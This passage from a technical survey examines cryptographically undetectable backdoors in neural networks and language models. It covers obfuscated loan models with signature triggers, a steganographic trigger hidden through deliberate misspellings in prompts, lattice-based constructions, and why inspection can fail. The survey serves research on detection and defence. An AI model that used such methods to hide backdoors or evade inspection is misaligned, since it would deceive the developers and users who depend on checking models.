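μ₁ + 2^-λ + μ₂.

Converting both obfuscated circuits into networks cannot help the detector, because the detector could do the conversion itself. The argument also holds for every fixed circuit C, so knowing the original network or the firm's training data does not help the bank.

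iO applies only if C and C_r are the same size, so C must be padded to make up for the generator and signature check that only C_r contains. Kalavasis and colleagues do not mention this padding. In ARC's game the attacker supplies both circuits and can pad the smaller one, but here the smaller circuit belongs to the honest firms. They would all have to add enough idle gates to match the size of a backdoored circuit. A standard obfuscator could do this for them by padding every circuit to a large fixed size. Without such a convention, the theorem does not rule out that a bank could detect the backdoor by counting gates.

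### What each ingredient contributes

The generator lets the proof replace the working check with one that never succeeds. A signature check alone would not allow this, because every message has a valid signature. A circuit that opened the backdoor for any valid signature would always differ from C on some inputs, so the proof would have no equivalent circuit to compare with C.

The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. If the circuit checked only the seed, the same proof would still show that the backdoor is undetectable, but every doctored application would contain the seed s*, and a customer who had paid for one approval could copy it into a friend's application. With the signature check, the customer can resubmit the same application but can't doctor a different one, because the signature covers w.

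Without obfuscation, the bank would see a generator and a signature verifier beside the loan model and could detect the backdoor. Other people still could not use it, because the circuit that Kalavasis and colleagues define contains only the public key, with which nobody can sign. Kalavasis and colleagues nevertheless write that this property, non-replicability, depends on obfuscation, on the grounds that a reader of the unobfuscated network would find the secret signing key.

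They also explain why the firm could not use a hard puzzle in place of the generator. One such puzzle is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of 0s and 1s makes a given Boolean formula true. The formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT x₁, for example, is true when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The firm could put a satisfiable formula into the model and open the backdoor for anyone who supplied a satisfying assignment. An honest model would contain an unsatisfiable formula. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that solves SAT for every formula, but the bank might still be able to tell these two models apart.

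However, the usual assumption about SAT is only that every efficient algorithm fails on some formulas. No single satisfiable formula is hard for all of them, because some fast algorithm has a satisfying assignment for that formula written into it. The firm needs a way to draw formulas at random so that every efficient algorithm does badly on a typical draw, which cryptographers call average-case hardness. The usual assumption about SAT does not provide this, but the security of the generator does. The question of whether v has a seed can be written as a SAT formula, so the generator in effect gives the firm a random hard formula together with its solution.

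### The theorem for classifiers

Assuming one-way functions and efficient iO, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for every L-Lipschitz network and every ε > 0, a firm can plant a backdoor with the following properties.

- No efficient algorithm with white-box access can distinguish the backdoored network from the honestly obfuscated one.
- The firm can turn any input into a trigger by changing each number by at most ε, and the network's output on the trigger is within ε of the value that the firm chose.
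- The backdoor is non-replicable.
- Planting it takes time polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the circuit, the security parameters, log L and log(1/ε).

Goldwasser and colleagues' two main constructions from 2022 each lack something that this one has.

| Construction | Honest training procedure | Access under which inspection fails | Non-replicable | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
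| Signature check (2022) | Any | Black-box | Yes | One-way functions |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | Random Fourier features only | White-box | No | Hardness of lattice problems |
| Obfuscated network (2024) | Any, followed by obfuscation | White-box | Yes | One-way functions and iO |

Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor for every training procedure without the obfuscation step. If the procedure is deterministic, for example, a bank with the training data could repeat it and compare the weights, and any difference would expose the firm. Obfuscation gives honest models random variation in which the firm can hide its change.

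They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". They did not build an obfuscated network or test a detector on one. They leave it to others to try practical versions that use heuristic obfuscation, which has no security proof.

### A second language model inside the first

The same method works for language models, with one additional assumption. A language model takes a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

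Tokens are discrete, so a circuit can take them as input without the rounding that the loan model's numbers required. Kalavasis and colleagues represent each token as a string with one bit for every token in the vocabulary, where only that token's own bit is 1. The honest model f becomes the circuit C, and a second language model f̂, which behaves as the attacker wishes, becomes Ĉ. The attacker combines them into one circuit in which f̂ stays inactive until a prompt contains the secret seed. In one of their examples, a student uses such a backdoor to alter academic records through an AI assistant.

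Text has no insignificant digits to hold the seed, so the attacker has to hide it in the wording. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a steganographic function exists for this purpose. (Steganography is the practice of hiding one message inside another.) The function consists of an encoder and a decoder such that

Decode(Encode(t, m)) = m

for every prompt t and every secret message m of a fixed length. The backdoored circuit decodes each prompt it receives and applies G to the result. If the output equals v, the circuit answers as f̂, and otherwise it answers as f.

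The paper illustrates the idea with deliberate typing errors. The sender and the model share a list of words with common misspellings, and each such word in a prompt carries one bit, 0 if spelled correctly and 1 if misspelled. Encoding a random 128-bit seed would take 128 of these words, about 64 of them misspelled, so a human reader would surely notice. Better encodings may exist, but the paper leaves their design to others. Its formal definition requires only that the decoder recover the message, so an encoder that replaced the whole prompt with the seed would satisfy it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a triggered prompt looks normal or keeps its meaning.

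The theorem assumes one-way functions, efficient iO and a steganographic function. Under these assumptions, an attacker can efficiently produce a model that gives the same output as f̂ on every prompt that encodes the seed. No efficient algorithm with white-box access can distinguish this model from the honest obfuscation of f. The proof is the same as the one for classifiers, except that it omits the signature.

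The guarantee about triggered prompts covers a single run of the model, which yields one token. To control a whole answer, the attacker needs a decoder that still finds the seed after the program has appended each new token. A decoder that reads only the beginning of the text could do this until the text exceeded the model's length limit and lost its beginning.

Padding also has to be larger here than for classifiers. A classifier's padding only has to match the size of a signature check, which is small compared with a large network, but a language model's has to match the size of f̂, which may be as large as f. In that case, every honest developer would have to release a circuit with enough idle gates for a second language model.

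The language-model backdoor is also replicable, because anyone who knows the encoding and obtains one triggered prompt can decode the seed and hide it in any other prompt. In a loan application, the signature occupies digits outside the signed content, so adding it leaves that content unchanged. A prompt has no such division, so hiding a signature in its wording changes the text the signature is supposed to cover. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore omit the signature, and they say it is not even clear how to define non-replicability for language models.

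### Would a buyer accept an obfuscated model?

As with ARC's theorem, a bank that refuses obfuscated models is not fooled, because "undetectable" only means indistinguishable from an honestly obfuscated model.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest firms would have good reasons to obfuscate their models. Developers of leading language models often keep the weights secret and only answer queries. If they could release an obfuscated model that revealed nothing beyond its answers, users could run it on their own computers without learning the developers' trade secrets. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code. Obfuscation might also protect people whose records are in the training data, because attackers can extract more from a model when they have its weights. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that it would not stop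 attacks that need only the model's answers, such as working out whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

The comparison with Office is partly persuasive. Banks already run a lot of software whose source code they have never seen, and a bank might well prefer running an unreadable model on its own machines to sending its customers' data to an outside firm.

The argument about trade secrets assumes that an obfuscated model is a virtual black box, which is impossible in general. iO doesn't guarantee how safe the firm's secrets are. A firm that cares most about secrecy can keep the model on its own servers, and then it can plant a backdoor with the 2022 signature check, without obfuscation.

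The obfuscation theorem therefore matters mainly for buyers who demand the complete model but accept it in a form that nobody can read. A bank that wants to inspect the weights has no reason to accept such a form, and a developer who publishes weights for others to adapt has no reason to obfuscate them. Kalavasis and colleagues even consider it an advantage that obfuscation stops people from reusing parts of a network for other tasks. They give no example of a firm that releases its neural networks this way, and iO is currently too inefficient for a firm to do so, as a later section discusses.

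The case for obfuscation is plausible for proprietary models that customers run themselves, if the technique ever becomes efficient enough to use. Those customers would then have a reason to refuse such models, or at least not to rely on inspection, because under the theorem's assumptions no efficient inspection can distinguish an honest obfuscated model from a backdoored one.

### Comparison with ARC's theorem

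Kalavasis and colleagues can hide a backdoor in any Lipschitz network, including one that makes good loan decisions, but their theorem covers only defenders who examine the model without a suspect input. Christiano and colleagues hide theirs even from a defender who has the trigger, but only in a pseudorandom function.

A bank that received a doctored loan application could easily expose the backdoor by setting the trailing digits of every field to zero and running the model again. In the example with L = 100, this changes the score of a genuine application by at most about 0.0001. In a doctored application, it removes the seed and the signature, so the score falls to what the original model would have given. The bank would notice the drop if the backdoor had raised the score substantially. Adding noise to the inputs works for the same reason, and a later section considers such defences.

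The undetectability proof fails at the step from C_r to C_v if the defender also receives a trigger. In that step, the person trying to break the generator has a string but doesn't know a seed for it, so she can build the circuit for the defender but can't supply a trigger. ARC's proof avoids this problem by using a puncturable PRF. The person trying to break the PRF knows the punctured point x* and can give it to the defender. However, this proof requires an original function whose value at x* nobody can predict.

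No theorem could combine the strengths of both results in ARC's game, because the bank can defend any model whose answers it can learn to predict, such as one with a simple income cut-off. A commercially useful model could still behave unpredictably on the inputs that might become triggers, but neither theorem proves that such a model exists.

The firm can turn any application into a trigger, so its backdoor is far more useful to a criminal than ARC's, which has a single random trigger. The same ability makes the backdoor vulnerable to the trailing-digits test, because every trigger has a close neighbour on which the model behaves normally.

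### Earlier and later constructions

In *Spoofing Generalization* (2021), Moitra, Mossel and Sandon had already used iO to show that a buyer may be unable to judge a model from its code. They asked whether a model that fits its training data perfectly will also be right on new data. In one of their examples, a pharmaceutical company publishes a study of two drugs along with a model that recommends one of them for each patient. Doctors can check the model against the published cases, but they can't easily run their own study.

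In one construction, a dishonest trainer produces one of two kinds of model with equal probability. The first kind is always right, while the second is right on the training data but no better than a coin toss overall. If iO and unique signature schemes (in which each message has exactly one valid signature) exist, no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds apart with more than 67% accuracy, even given the training data and the complete model. Every valid input contains a signature, so testers can recognise valid inputs but can't produce new ones.

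The proof shows that a successful tester could be used to forge signatures. Suppose that programs A and B differ only on inputs that contain an unknown signature, and that a tester can tell their obfuscations apart. A forger writes a third program that checks whether its input contains a valid signature on the message in question. If it does, the program behaves like A when the signature's first bit is 1 and like B when it is 0. On all other inputs A and B agree, so the program can follow either. Since the message has only one valid signature, the third program computes the same function as either A or B. The forger pads the programs to equal size, obfuscates the third one and gives it to the tester, whose answer reveals the first bit. The forger repeats this for every bit to recover the whole signature.

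Moitra and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs no unproven assumption but lets the dishonest trainer compute for longer than the tester. In both results, the bad model errs on about half of new inputs, so a bank would catch it by testing it on a few dozen past applications that the bank had kept back. Such a test would not detect the backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues, because their model errs only on triggers.

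Later research has mostly moved away from obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues call iO "a heavy cryptographic hammer", and their backdoor for deep networks leaves the weights unobfuscated. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes iO as still impractical and turns to pre-trained classifiers, for which undetectability is harder to define than in the 2022 white-box constructions. Honest random Fourier features have weights from a known distribution, so the claim that backdoored weights look honest has a precise meaning. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in an ordinary pre-trained network, so it is less clear what a backdoored one has to resemble.

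Other researchers have begun to implement the 2022 backdoors. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the signature-based backdoor to image classifiers and also considers benign uses, such as protecting a developer's intellectual property. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports statistical tests on the weights and behaviour of an implemented version. Such tests can reveal a flawed implementation, but passing them is much weaker evidence than a proof, which covers every efficient test. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) presents a cryptographic backdoor for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The backdoor is designed so that defenders cannot trigger it before deployment, even with white-box access.

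## Whether weaker assumptions would be enough

The two theorems about obfuscated models assume one-way functions and iO. Most later constructions don't use iO, but they don't address ARC's game, in which the defender has the trigger. An attacker in that game may not need iO either.

### What any proof must assume

Some hardness assumption is unavoidable. Suppose P = NP, which means that if solutions to a problem can be checked efficiently, they can also be found efficiently. A defender could then learn any polynomial-size circuit by labelling random inputs and searching for a circuit of the permitted size that fits all the labels. If every circuit in the class can be described in at most a million bits, there are about 2^1,000,000 candidates. A candidate that errs on more than 1% of inputs fits m random examples with probability at most 0.99^m, so about 69 million examples would eliminate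 all such candidates with 99% certainty. The class would therefore be efficiently PAC learnable, and so efficiently defendable.

iO would still exist. The obfuscator that outputs the first equivalent circuit in a fixed list is slow because it has to search for inputs on which circuits differ, and then for the first circuit that has no such input. If P = NP, both searches are fast. Because iO would exist even though efficient defenders could succeed, iO alone cannot support the theorem.

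An attacker who runs in polynomial time, as ARC's does, also needs one-way functions. A program can toss the game's coin, play the attacker's part with further random bits and output the pair that the defender receives. Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could take such an output and find random bits that produce it, drawn almost evenly from all the possibilities. Those bits include the coin toss, which the pair almost always determines, by the statistical theorem, if the attacker's backdoors are valid and rare enough. The defender would then almost always read the toss correctly. The game also allows attackers with unlimited time, and for them the learning argument shows only that P must differ from NP.

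Anyone who already assumes iO needs to assume little more to get one-way functions. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues proved in 2014 that one-way functions exist if iO exists and no efficient algorithm solves SAT, even one that only has to work for infinitely many formula lengths. Let Z be a circuit that always returns 0. The one-way function maps the obfuscator's random bits to the obfuscated version of Z. An efficient algorithm that inverted this function could also be used to solve SAT. One would write the formula as a circuit C of the same size as Z, obfuscate C, and use the algorithm to look for random bits with which the obfuscator turns Z into the same result.

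- If no assignment satisfies the formula, C and Z are equivalent, so by iO the algorithm succeeds about as often as it does on Z.
- If some assignment satisfies it, the obfuscated C returns 1 on that input, and no random bits can turn Z into such a circuit.

With iO, the worst-case hardness of SAT is enough for ARC's theorem. Kalavasis and colleagues rejected SAT as a puzzle for their backdoor because its hardness is only worst-case. But they already assume iO, and together with iO, worst-case hardness would give them the one-way functions they need.

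### A key that hides the punctured point

In a footnote, ARC suggests that a private puncturable PRF might replace the obfuscated one. A punctured key from the tree construction shows which input is missing, so ARC's attacker needs obfuscation to hide that input. The punctured key of a private puncturable PRF itself hides the input from every efficient algorithm.

The earliest constructions of private puncturable PRFs needed strong assumptions because they used iO or multilinear maps, a similarly powerful tool. In *Private Puncturable PRFs From Standard Lattice Assumptions* (2017), Boneh, Kim and Montgomery built one from two assumptions that are more conventional. Canetti and Chen independently achieved a more general form of private puncturing in the same year.

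The main assumption is that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE uses a modulus q and a secret vector s of whole numbers. Each sample consists of a random vector a and the product ⟨a, s⟩ plus a small random error, reduced modulo q. For example, if q = 97, s = (5, 12) and a = (20, 31), the product is 472, which is 84 modulo 97, and adding an error of 1 gives 85. Without the errors, anyone could recover s by solving linear equations. The assumption is that when errors are added and the vectors are much larger, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the samples from random numbers. The other assumption, one-dimensional short integer solution (1D-SIS), is that no efficient algorithm can find a short non-zero vector of whole numbers whose product with a given random vector is 0 modulo q. Both problems are as hard as the worst cases of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points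 in many dimensions).

In the construction by Boneh and colleagues, the punctured key contains an encryption of x*. To evaluate the function at x, the key's holder tests whether x equals x* without decrypting x*. If the two differ, the test adds only small errors to the result, which rounding removes. If they match, it adds an amount that looks random, so the result at x* is wrong.

### Playing ARC's game without an obfuscator

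ARC did not prove that this kind of PRF would be enough, and no published proof seems to exist, but the result follows from the definitions of Boneh and colleagues. The attacker makes D uniform and draws a key K and a random point z. The original function f is a circuit that evaluates a one-bit PRF with K punctured at z. When the trigger x* arrives, the attacker builds f* in the same way, with K punctured at x* instead. The key in f has to be punctured too, because a full key has a different form, which the defender would notice.

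The two functions rarely disagree. Apart from z and x*, they can differ only on inputs where a punctured key gives a wrong value. Boneh and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find such an input, so a random input has only a negligible chance of being one. The probability of disagreement is therefore below any inverse-polynomial limit on ε, although it may not be as small as the 2^-n in ARC's proof.

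The defender can't tell (f, x) from (f*, x*). Under the privacy definition, someone who chooses a point and receives one key can't tell whether the key is punctured at that point or at the all-zeros point. The defender therefore can't distinguish the key in f*, which is punctured at x*, from one punctured at all zeros, even though it knows x*. The same holds for the key in f, which is punctured at z. If the keys in both circuits were punctured at all zeros, the two pairs would have the same distribution, because x and x* are both uniform.

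The attacker doesn't control what f* returns at x*. The original function returns K's true bit there, which looks random to anyone who holds the key punctured at x*. The two functions therefore disagree at x* only about half the time. When they agree, f* is not valid, and the defender wins any round in which it receives f*.

Suppose the defender accepts honest pairs with probability a. It must accept backdoored pairs with almost the same probability, and it can't tell which of them are valid. Up to a negligible amount, it wins with probability

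½a + ½(1 − a + ½a) = ½ + ¼a,

which is at most 3/4. A defender who accepts everything reaches this limit. Efficient defendability would require a confidence of 90%, 99% or any other target below 100%, so if LWE and 1D-SIS are hard, polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable. As before, the attacker can fix a K and z for which a given detector does no better than its average.

Boneh and colleagues prove security only for points named in advance, which is enough here because x* doesn't depend on K. Yang (2023) removes the restriction.

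### Setting the bit at the trigger

The privately programmable PRFs in *Privately Constraining and Programming PRFs, the LWE Way* (Peikert and Shiehian, 2018) give the attacker the control it lacks, because whoever creates the modified key also chooses the value it gives at the hidden point. The method produces a key for the sum of the original function and a second function that the key hides. To program one point, the key's creator uses a second function that is 0 at every other point. Previous constructions of these PRFs needed iO.

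The attacker can now use a key programmed at z with a random bit for f, and a key programmed at x* with the opposite of K's true bit for f*. The privacy definition doesn't directly cover f*, because it assumes a random programmed bit and the flipped bit depends on K. But if the attacker instead programmed x* with a random bit y, K's true bit at x* would still look random to a defender holding the programmed key, so the defender couldn't tell whether y matched it. Keys programmed with the flipped bit therefore look the same as keys programmed with a random bit, which hide x* by the privacy definition.

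Any efficient defender would then do at most negligibly better than a coin toss, as in ARC's theorem. Like the argument for 3/4, this is a deduction from published definitions, not a published theorem. It assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to approximate even within a factor that grows almost exponentially with the dimension. This assumption is stronger than hardness for polynomial factors, but cryptographers commonly make it.

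These PRFs are secure only against someone who sees a single modified key. Peikert and Shiehian point out that hiding general restrictions from someone with two keys would imply iO, by a result of Canetti and Chen. ARC's defender receives only one function, so the attacker can rely on single-key security, which that result does not cover.

The lattice argument may also answer ARC's open question about formulas. Evaluating the function of Boneh and colleagues mostly takes matrix multiplications and an equality test, so the circuit's depth appears to grow only as a fixed power of the logarithm of the key length. The attacker could use keys and PRF inputs whose length is a fixed power of log n, and ignore the other input bits. For large n, the depth would then be below log₂ n. A defender that runs in time polynomial in n would run in time subexponential in the key length. If LWE and 1D-SIS withstand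 subexponential-time attacks, formulas are not efficiently defendable. This is only a sketch, and a full proof would have to check the depth and the security bounds.

Lattice assumptions add to the evidence from cube roots that formulas are hard to learn. According to *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026), Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram showed that if a structured version of LWE is hard for quantum computers, no efficient quantum algorithm can learn constant-depth threshold circuits, even with queries. Formulas can simulate these circuits, so they are at least as hard to learn.

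### Continuous learning with errors

The functions in these lattice arguments are still pseudorandom, so they are no more useful as loan models than ARC's, but the random Fourier features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues works in a model trained on real data. It relies on the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) assumption. Each CLWE sample consists of a random vector g, whose real coordinates are drawn from a bell curve, and the fractional part of γ⟨g, w⟩ plus a small error, where w is a secret vector of length 1 and γ is a scaling factor. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these fractional parts from random ones.

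The firm creates the backdoor by drawing hidden weights g for which γ⟨g, w⟩ is close to a whole number plus ½. The weights then lie in thin layers, evenly spaced along w. With γ = 4, for example, their components along w would be close to ±0.125, ±0.375, ±0.625 and so on, although a secure scheme needs a much larger γ. The weights follow an ordinary bell curve in every direction perpendicular to w, so the layers are hard to find without knowing w.

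Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)) for some offset b. Adding γw to the application x increases ⟨g, x⟩ by about a whole number plus ½, which turns the angle by an extra half circle and reverses the sign of the cosine.

CLWE protects the firm only while the bank sees nothing else that depends on the secret w. A doctored application is x + γw, so it reveals information about w. In the extreme case where x is all zeros, the bank would receive γw itself and could immediately expose the layers by multiplying it by the weights. The 2022 proof therefore covers only static detection.

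### White-box backdoors without iO

Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether something weaker than iO is enough for a white-box undetectable backdoor. The answer depends on what honest models look like. Suppose every honest firm attached a signature check to its model and then deleted the signing key. A dishonest firm could create a backdoor just by keeping the key. Honest and backdoored models would have exactly the same distribution, and the backdoor would require only one-way functions. But an honest firm has no reason to attach such a check, so a useful answer has to start from models that honest firms would plausibly release.

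Bogdanov and colleagues come closest to this with their backdoor for deep networks. The random matrix in the first layer has far fewer rows than columns. The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector z with entries of 1 or −1, and draws each row so that its product with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input then barely changes the first layer's output.

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, and ignoring constants, the trainer can get the change down to around 10^-28. Without the secret, the best known efficient algorithm for finding such a vector only gets it down to about 10. If standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm without the secret can get close to 10^-28.

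Planting z makes matrices with many suitable vectors slightly more likely than they should be. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this gives even a detector with unlimited computing power an advantage of at most √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, and that an efficient test can come close to the bound. In the example, √(m/n) is 10%. A bank could not be confident in such a test, but the backdoor is much easier to detect than one that gives efficient tests only a negligible advantage.

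This partly answers Kalavasis and colleagues' question. It does not need iO and leaves the network readable, but it restricts the architecture and requires inputs to be whole numbers within a fixed range. It also gives the firm a different power, since the firm could change every field of an approved application by one unit while keeping almost the same score, but could not use z to get an arbitrary refused application approved.

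Two other constructions from 2026 target image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* bases computational undetectability for pre-trained classifiers on sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a direction with few non-zero coordinates along which random data vary unusually. They say that *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* offers empirical evidence that its backdoors withstand defences applied after training. The obfuscation theorem gives the firm a provably undetectable way to choose the output of an arbitrary Lipschitz network on any application the firm alters. Neither these two constructions nor the one by Bogdanov and colleagues does this. It remains an open question whether standard assumptions can provide it for honest models that firms would plausibly release.

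## How secure and how costly indistinguishability obfuscation is

The published theorems of ARC and of Kalavasis and colleagues rely on iO, but nobody has proved that iO exists. Cryptographers instead build obfuscators and show that anyone who broke them could also solve some other problem that seems hard. For several years after the first attempt, many of those problems turned out to be easy.

### The first candidate

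Barak and colleagues defined iO in 2001, but for twelve years nobody knew how to build an efficient obfuscator for general circuits. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) proposed the first one. Its method uses Barrington's theorem to turn a circuit of logarithmic depth into a long product of matrices. Each step has two 5 × 5 matrices, one for each value of a particular input bit. To evaluate the circuit on an input x, one picks the matrix that matches the bit's value at each step and multiplies the chosen matrices in order. The result is the identity matrix if the circuit's output is 0, and some other matrix if it is 1. A circuit of depth 10 needs at most 4^10 steps, or about a million.

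These matrices would reveal a lot about the circuit, so the obfuscator disguises them. It replaces each matrix M_i with R_(i−1) · M_i · R_i^(−1), where the R's are random matrices that cancel only when someone multiplies the steps in the right order. It then encodes every entry with a multilinear map, which lets anyone add hidden numbers, multiply them up to a fixed number of times, and check whether the final result is zero. The encoding also prevents anyone from setting the same input bit to 0 at one step and to 1 at another.

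Security depended on a new assumption about the encoded matrices. Garg and colleagues supported this assumption with a proof in a generic model, where an attacker can perform only the operations the designers intended.

### Zeroizing attacks

Real attackers can also look at the number that the zero test produces. *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, by Apon, Huang and colleagues, describes an early obfuscator whose encoding works modulo q, the product of thousands of secret primes. To test for zero, one multiplies the encoded value by a public constant and reduces the result modulo q. If the hidden value is zero, the number is already far smaller than q, so the reduction leaves it unchanged. The attacker then has an exact whole number that depends on the secret primes and on the random noise in the encoding. By running a program on many inputs, an attacker can collect many of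 these numbers and often solve for the secrets. Cryptographers call this a zeroizing attack.

Designers repaired their schemes, but attackers broke many of the repairs, as well as the 2013 assumption. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) cite a dozen papers on these attacks and repairs, and observe that every previous construction needed an assumption its designers had made up for the purpose.

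Meanwhile, other researchers reduced the degree of the map, which is the number of hidden values it must multiply together. By 2017, Ananth and Sahai had reduced it to five in *Projective Arithmetic Functional Encryption and Indistinguishability Obfuscation From Degree-5 Multilinear Maps*. The target was two, because cryptographers have used maps of degree two, called pairings, since about 2000 and trust them. Some constructions reached degree two before 2020, but only by using unusual pseudorandom generators that had hardly been studied.

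### Four older assumptions

Jain and colleagues presented the first construction that did without any such invention. It uses four assumptions.

- Symmetric external Diffie–Hellman (SXDH): in either of two groups connected by a pairing, no efficient algorithm that sees g, g^x and g^y can tell g^(xy) from a random element. Cryptographers have studied this version since 2005 and the underlying Diffie–Hellman problem since the 1970s.
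- Learning with errors (LWE), which the previous section described: no efficient algorithm can tell linear equations with small errors from random ones. Regev introduced it in 2005.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields: no efficient algorithm can tell linear equations modulo a large prime, a few of which have completely random right-hand sides, from equations whose right-hand sides are all random. Research on random linear codes, from which the problem comes, began in the 1950s, and the general form of the assumption dates from 2009.
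- Local pseudorandom generators: some generator stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) bits that look random, for a constant τ > 0, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. Goldreich proposed generators of this kind in 2000.

For example, the LPN assumption might allow 1% of the equations to be random when there are 10,000 unknowns. An attacker could pick 10,000 equations and solve them as if all were correct, but this succeeds with probability of about 2 × 10^-44. Known attacks are faster than trying every possible secret, but none runs in polynomial time.

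Cryptographers introduced all four assumptions for purposes other than iO and have used them in many other schemes. This is much better evidence than the early candidates had. The general problems have long histories, but the exact parameters are sometimes newer. According to Jain and colleagues, nobody explicitly posed LPN with both large fields and such a low error rate until 2018.

Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025) report in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* that later versions need only three assumptions and no longer use LWE. These versions keep LPN over large fields and replace SXDH with the decisional linear assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm given g₁^a and g₂^b can tell g₃^(a+b) from a random element. The third assumption is either that a local generator exists or sparse LPN, a variant of LPN in which each equation involves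 only a few unknowns.

### From the assumptions to an obfuscator

The construction first builds functional encryption and then turns it into iO. In functional encryption, the holder of a key for a function g can compute g(m) from an encryption of m but learns nothing else about m.

A pairing gives a limited form of this. It lets anyone multiply two hidden numbers, but the product is hidden in a third group, whose elements cannot be paired again. Functional encryption from pairings can therefore only compute expressions of degree two in the hidden data. Encryption based on LWE can handle more complicated computations, but decrypting the result reveals small errors that depend on secrets. The construction has to mask these errors with pseudorandom noise, and it must compute that noise with an expression of degree two.

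Local generators usually have a higher degree, since a bit that depends on five seed bits may be a polynomial of degree five. Jain and colleagues get around this by publishing the seed σ in disguise, as

b = sA + e + σ.

Here A is a public random matrix, s is a secret vector that is much shorter than σ, and e contains the rare errors of LPN. By the LPN assumption, b looks random, so it hides σ. But b − sA equals σ + e, which matches σ almost everywhere, so one can apply the generator to b − sA instead of σ.

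Since b and A are public, only s counts towards the degree. The construction stores all products of up to three entries of s in the hidden part of the seed. Multiplying two stored products gives any product of up to six entries, so an expression of degree five in s has degree two in the stored products. The number of stored products stays manageable because s is short.

The errors in e still spoil some outputs. If 1% of the seed positions are wrong and each output depends on five positions, up to about 5% of the outputs are wrong. The corrections have to stay hidden, because anyone who knew which equations contained errors could discard them and solve the rest for s. Storing a separate correction for every output would make the seed as long as the output, and a generator's seed has to be shorter. But most of the corrections are zero, and a table that is mostly zeros can be compressed. A 100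 × 100 table with ten non-zero entries is the product of a 100 × 10 table and a 10 × 100 table, which together hold 2,000 numbers instead of 10,000. Multiplying the two tables is again a computation of degree two.

With the noise in place, earlier results give functional encryption for all circuits. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Functional Encryption* (Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan, 2015) showed how to build iO from it. The construction can be pictured as a tree like that of the pseudorandom function. The obfuscated program contains an encryption of the circuit C at the root and one key for each level. To evaluate C on 101, one uses the first key to turn the root into an encryption of C with the prefix 1. The next two keys extend the prefix to 10 and 101. A final key reveals C(101), and C itself stays hidden throughout.

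Decrypting with each key also runs the encryption algorithm for the next level. If encrypting a message took as long as computing the function on it, the running time would multiply from level to level and the program would grow exponentially. The functional encryption must therefore be compact, meaning that encrypting a message is much faster than computing the function on it.

### What subexponential hardness demands

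The security proof is a hybrid argument that replaces a circuit C₀ with an equivalent circuit C₁ one input at a time. For n-bit inputs, this takes at least 2^n steps, so a negligible advantage at each step is not small enough.

Jain and colleagues therefore assume subexponential hardness, which means that for some constant c > 0, an algorithm that runs for 2^(λ^c) steps has an advantage of at most about 2^(−λ^c), where λ is the security parameter. The designer can then choose λ large enough that the total advantage, summed over all inputs, is still tiny.

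If the inputs have 128 bits and the sum should be at most 2^-128, λ^c must be at least 256. That requires a λ of about 65,000 if c is ½, and about 17 million if c is ⅓. These figures ignore constants and the smaller steps within each replacement. The loan application with 20 fields of 52 bits each has a 1,040-bit input, so even c = ½ requires a λ of about 1.4 million. By comparison, lattice-based encryption in everyday use has secret vectors of around a thousand entries.

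ARC's proof needs only a weaker obfuscator, since it uses iO in a single step and requires it to withstand only polynomial-time detectors. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) studies what else such an obfuscator can do. But nobody knows how to build one without the stronger assumptions. Assuming only polynomial hardness, Jain and colleagues obtain functional encryption but not iO.

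### Why the pairings fall to a quantum computer

Both SXDH and the decisional linear assumption fail if someone can compute discrete logarithms, that is, find x from g and g^x. Shor showed in 1994 how a large quantum computer could do this efficiently. His algorithm uses the function

h(a, b) = g^a · (g^x)^(−b),

which does not change when a increases by x and b by 1. A quantum computer can evaluate h on a superposition of all pairs (a, b) and find this hidden period with a quantum Fourier transform. Anyone who has x can raise g^y to the power x and check whether the result matches the third element in the SXDH problem.

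The construction by Jain and colleagues and its later versions therefore support ARC's theorem only for defenders with ordinary computers. A bank could store a suspicious model and examine it years later with a quantum computer, though it would probably have replaced the model by then.

No known quantum algorithm solves LWE or LPN efficiently, so cryptographers would like to build iO from LWE alone. However, a claimed fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely related to lattice problems such as LWE, alarmed cryptographers for about a week. *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, discusses the claim, which now appears to be wrong, according to the episode's notes.

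### Obfuscation from lattices

Most lattice proposals encrypt the circuit in a way that lets anyone compute encryptions of its outputs without decrypting the circuit. The obfuscator also publishes a hint that decrypts these outputs and, ideally, nothing else.

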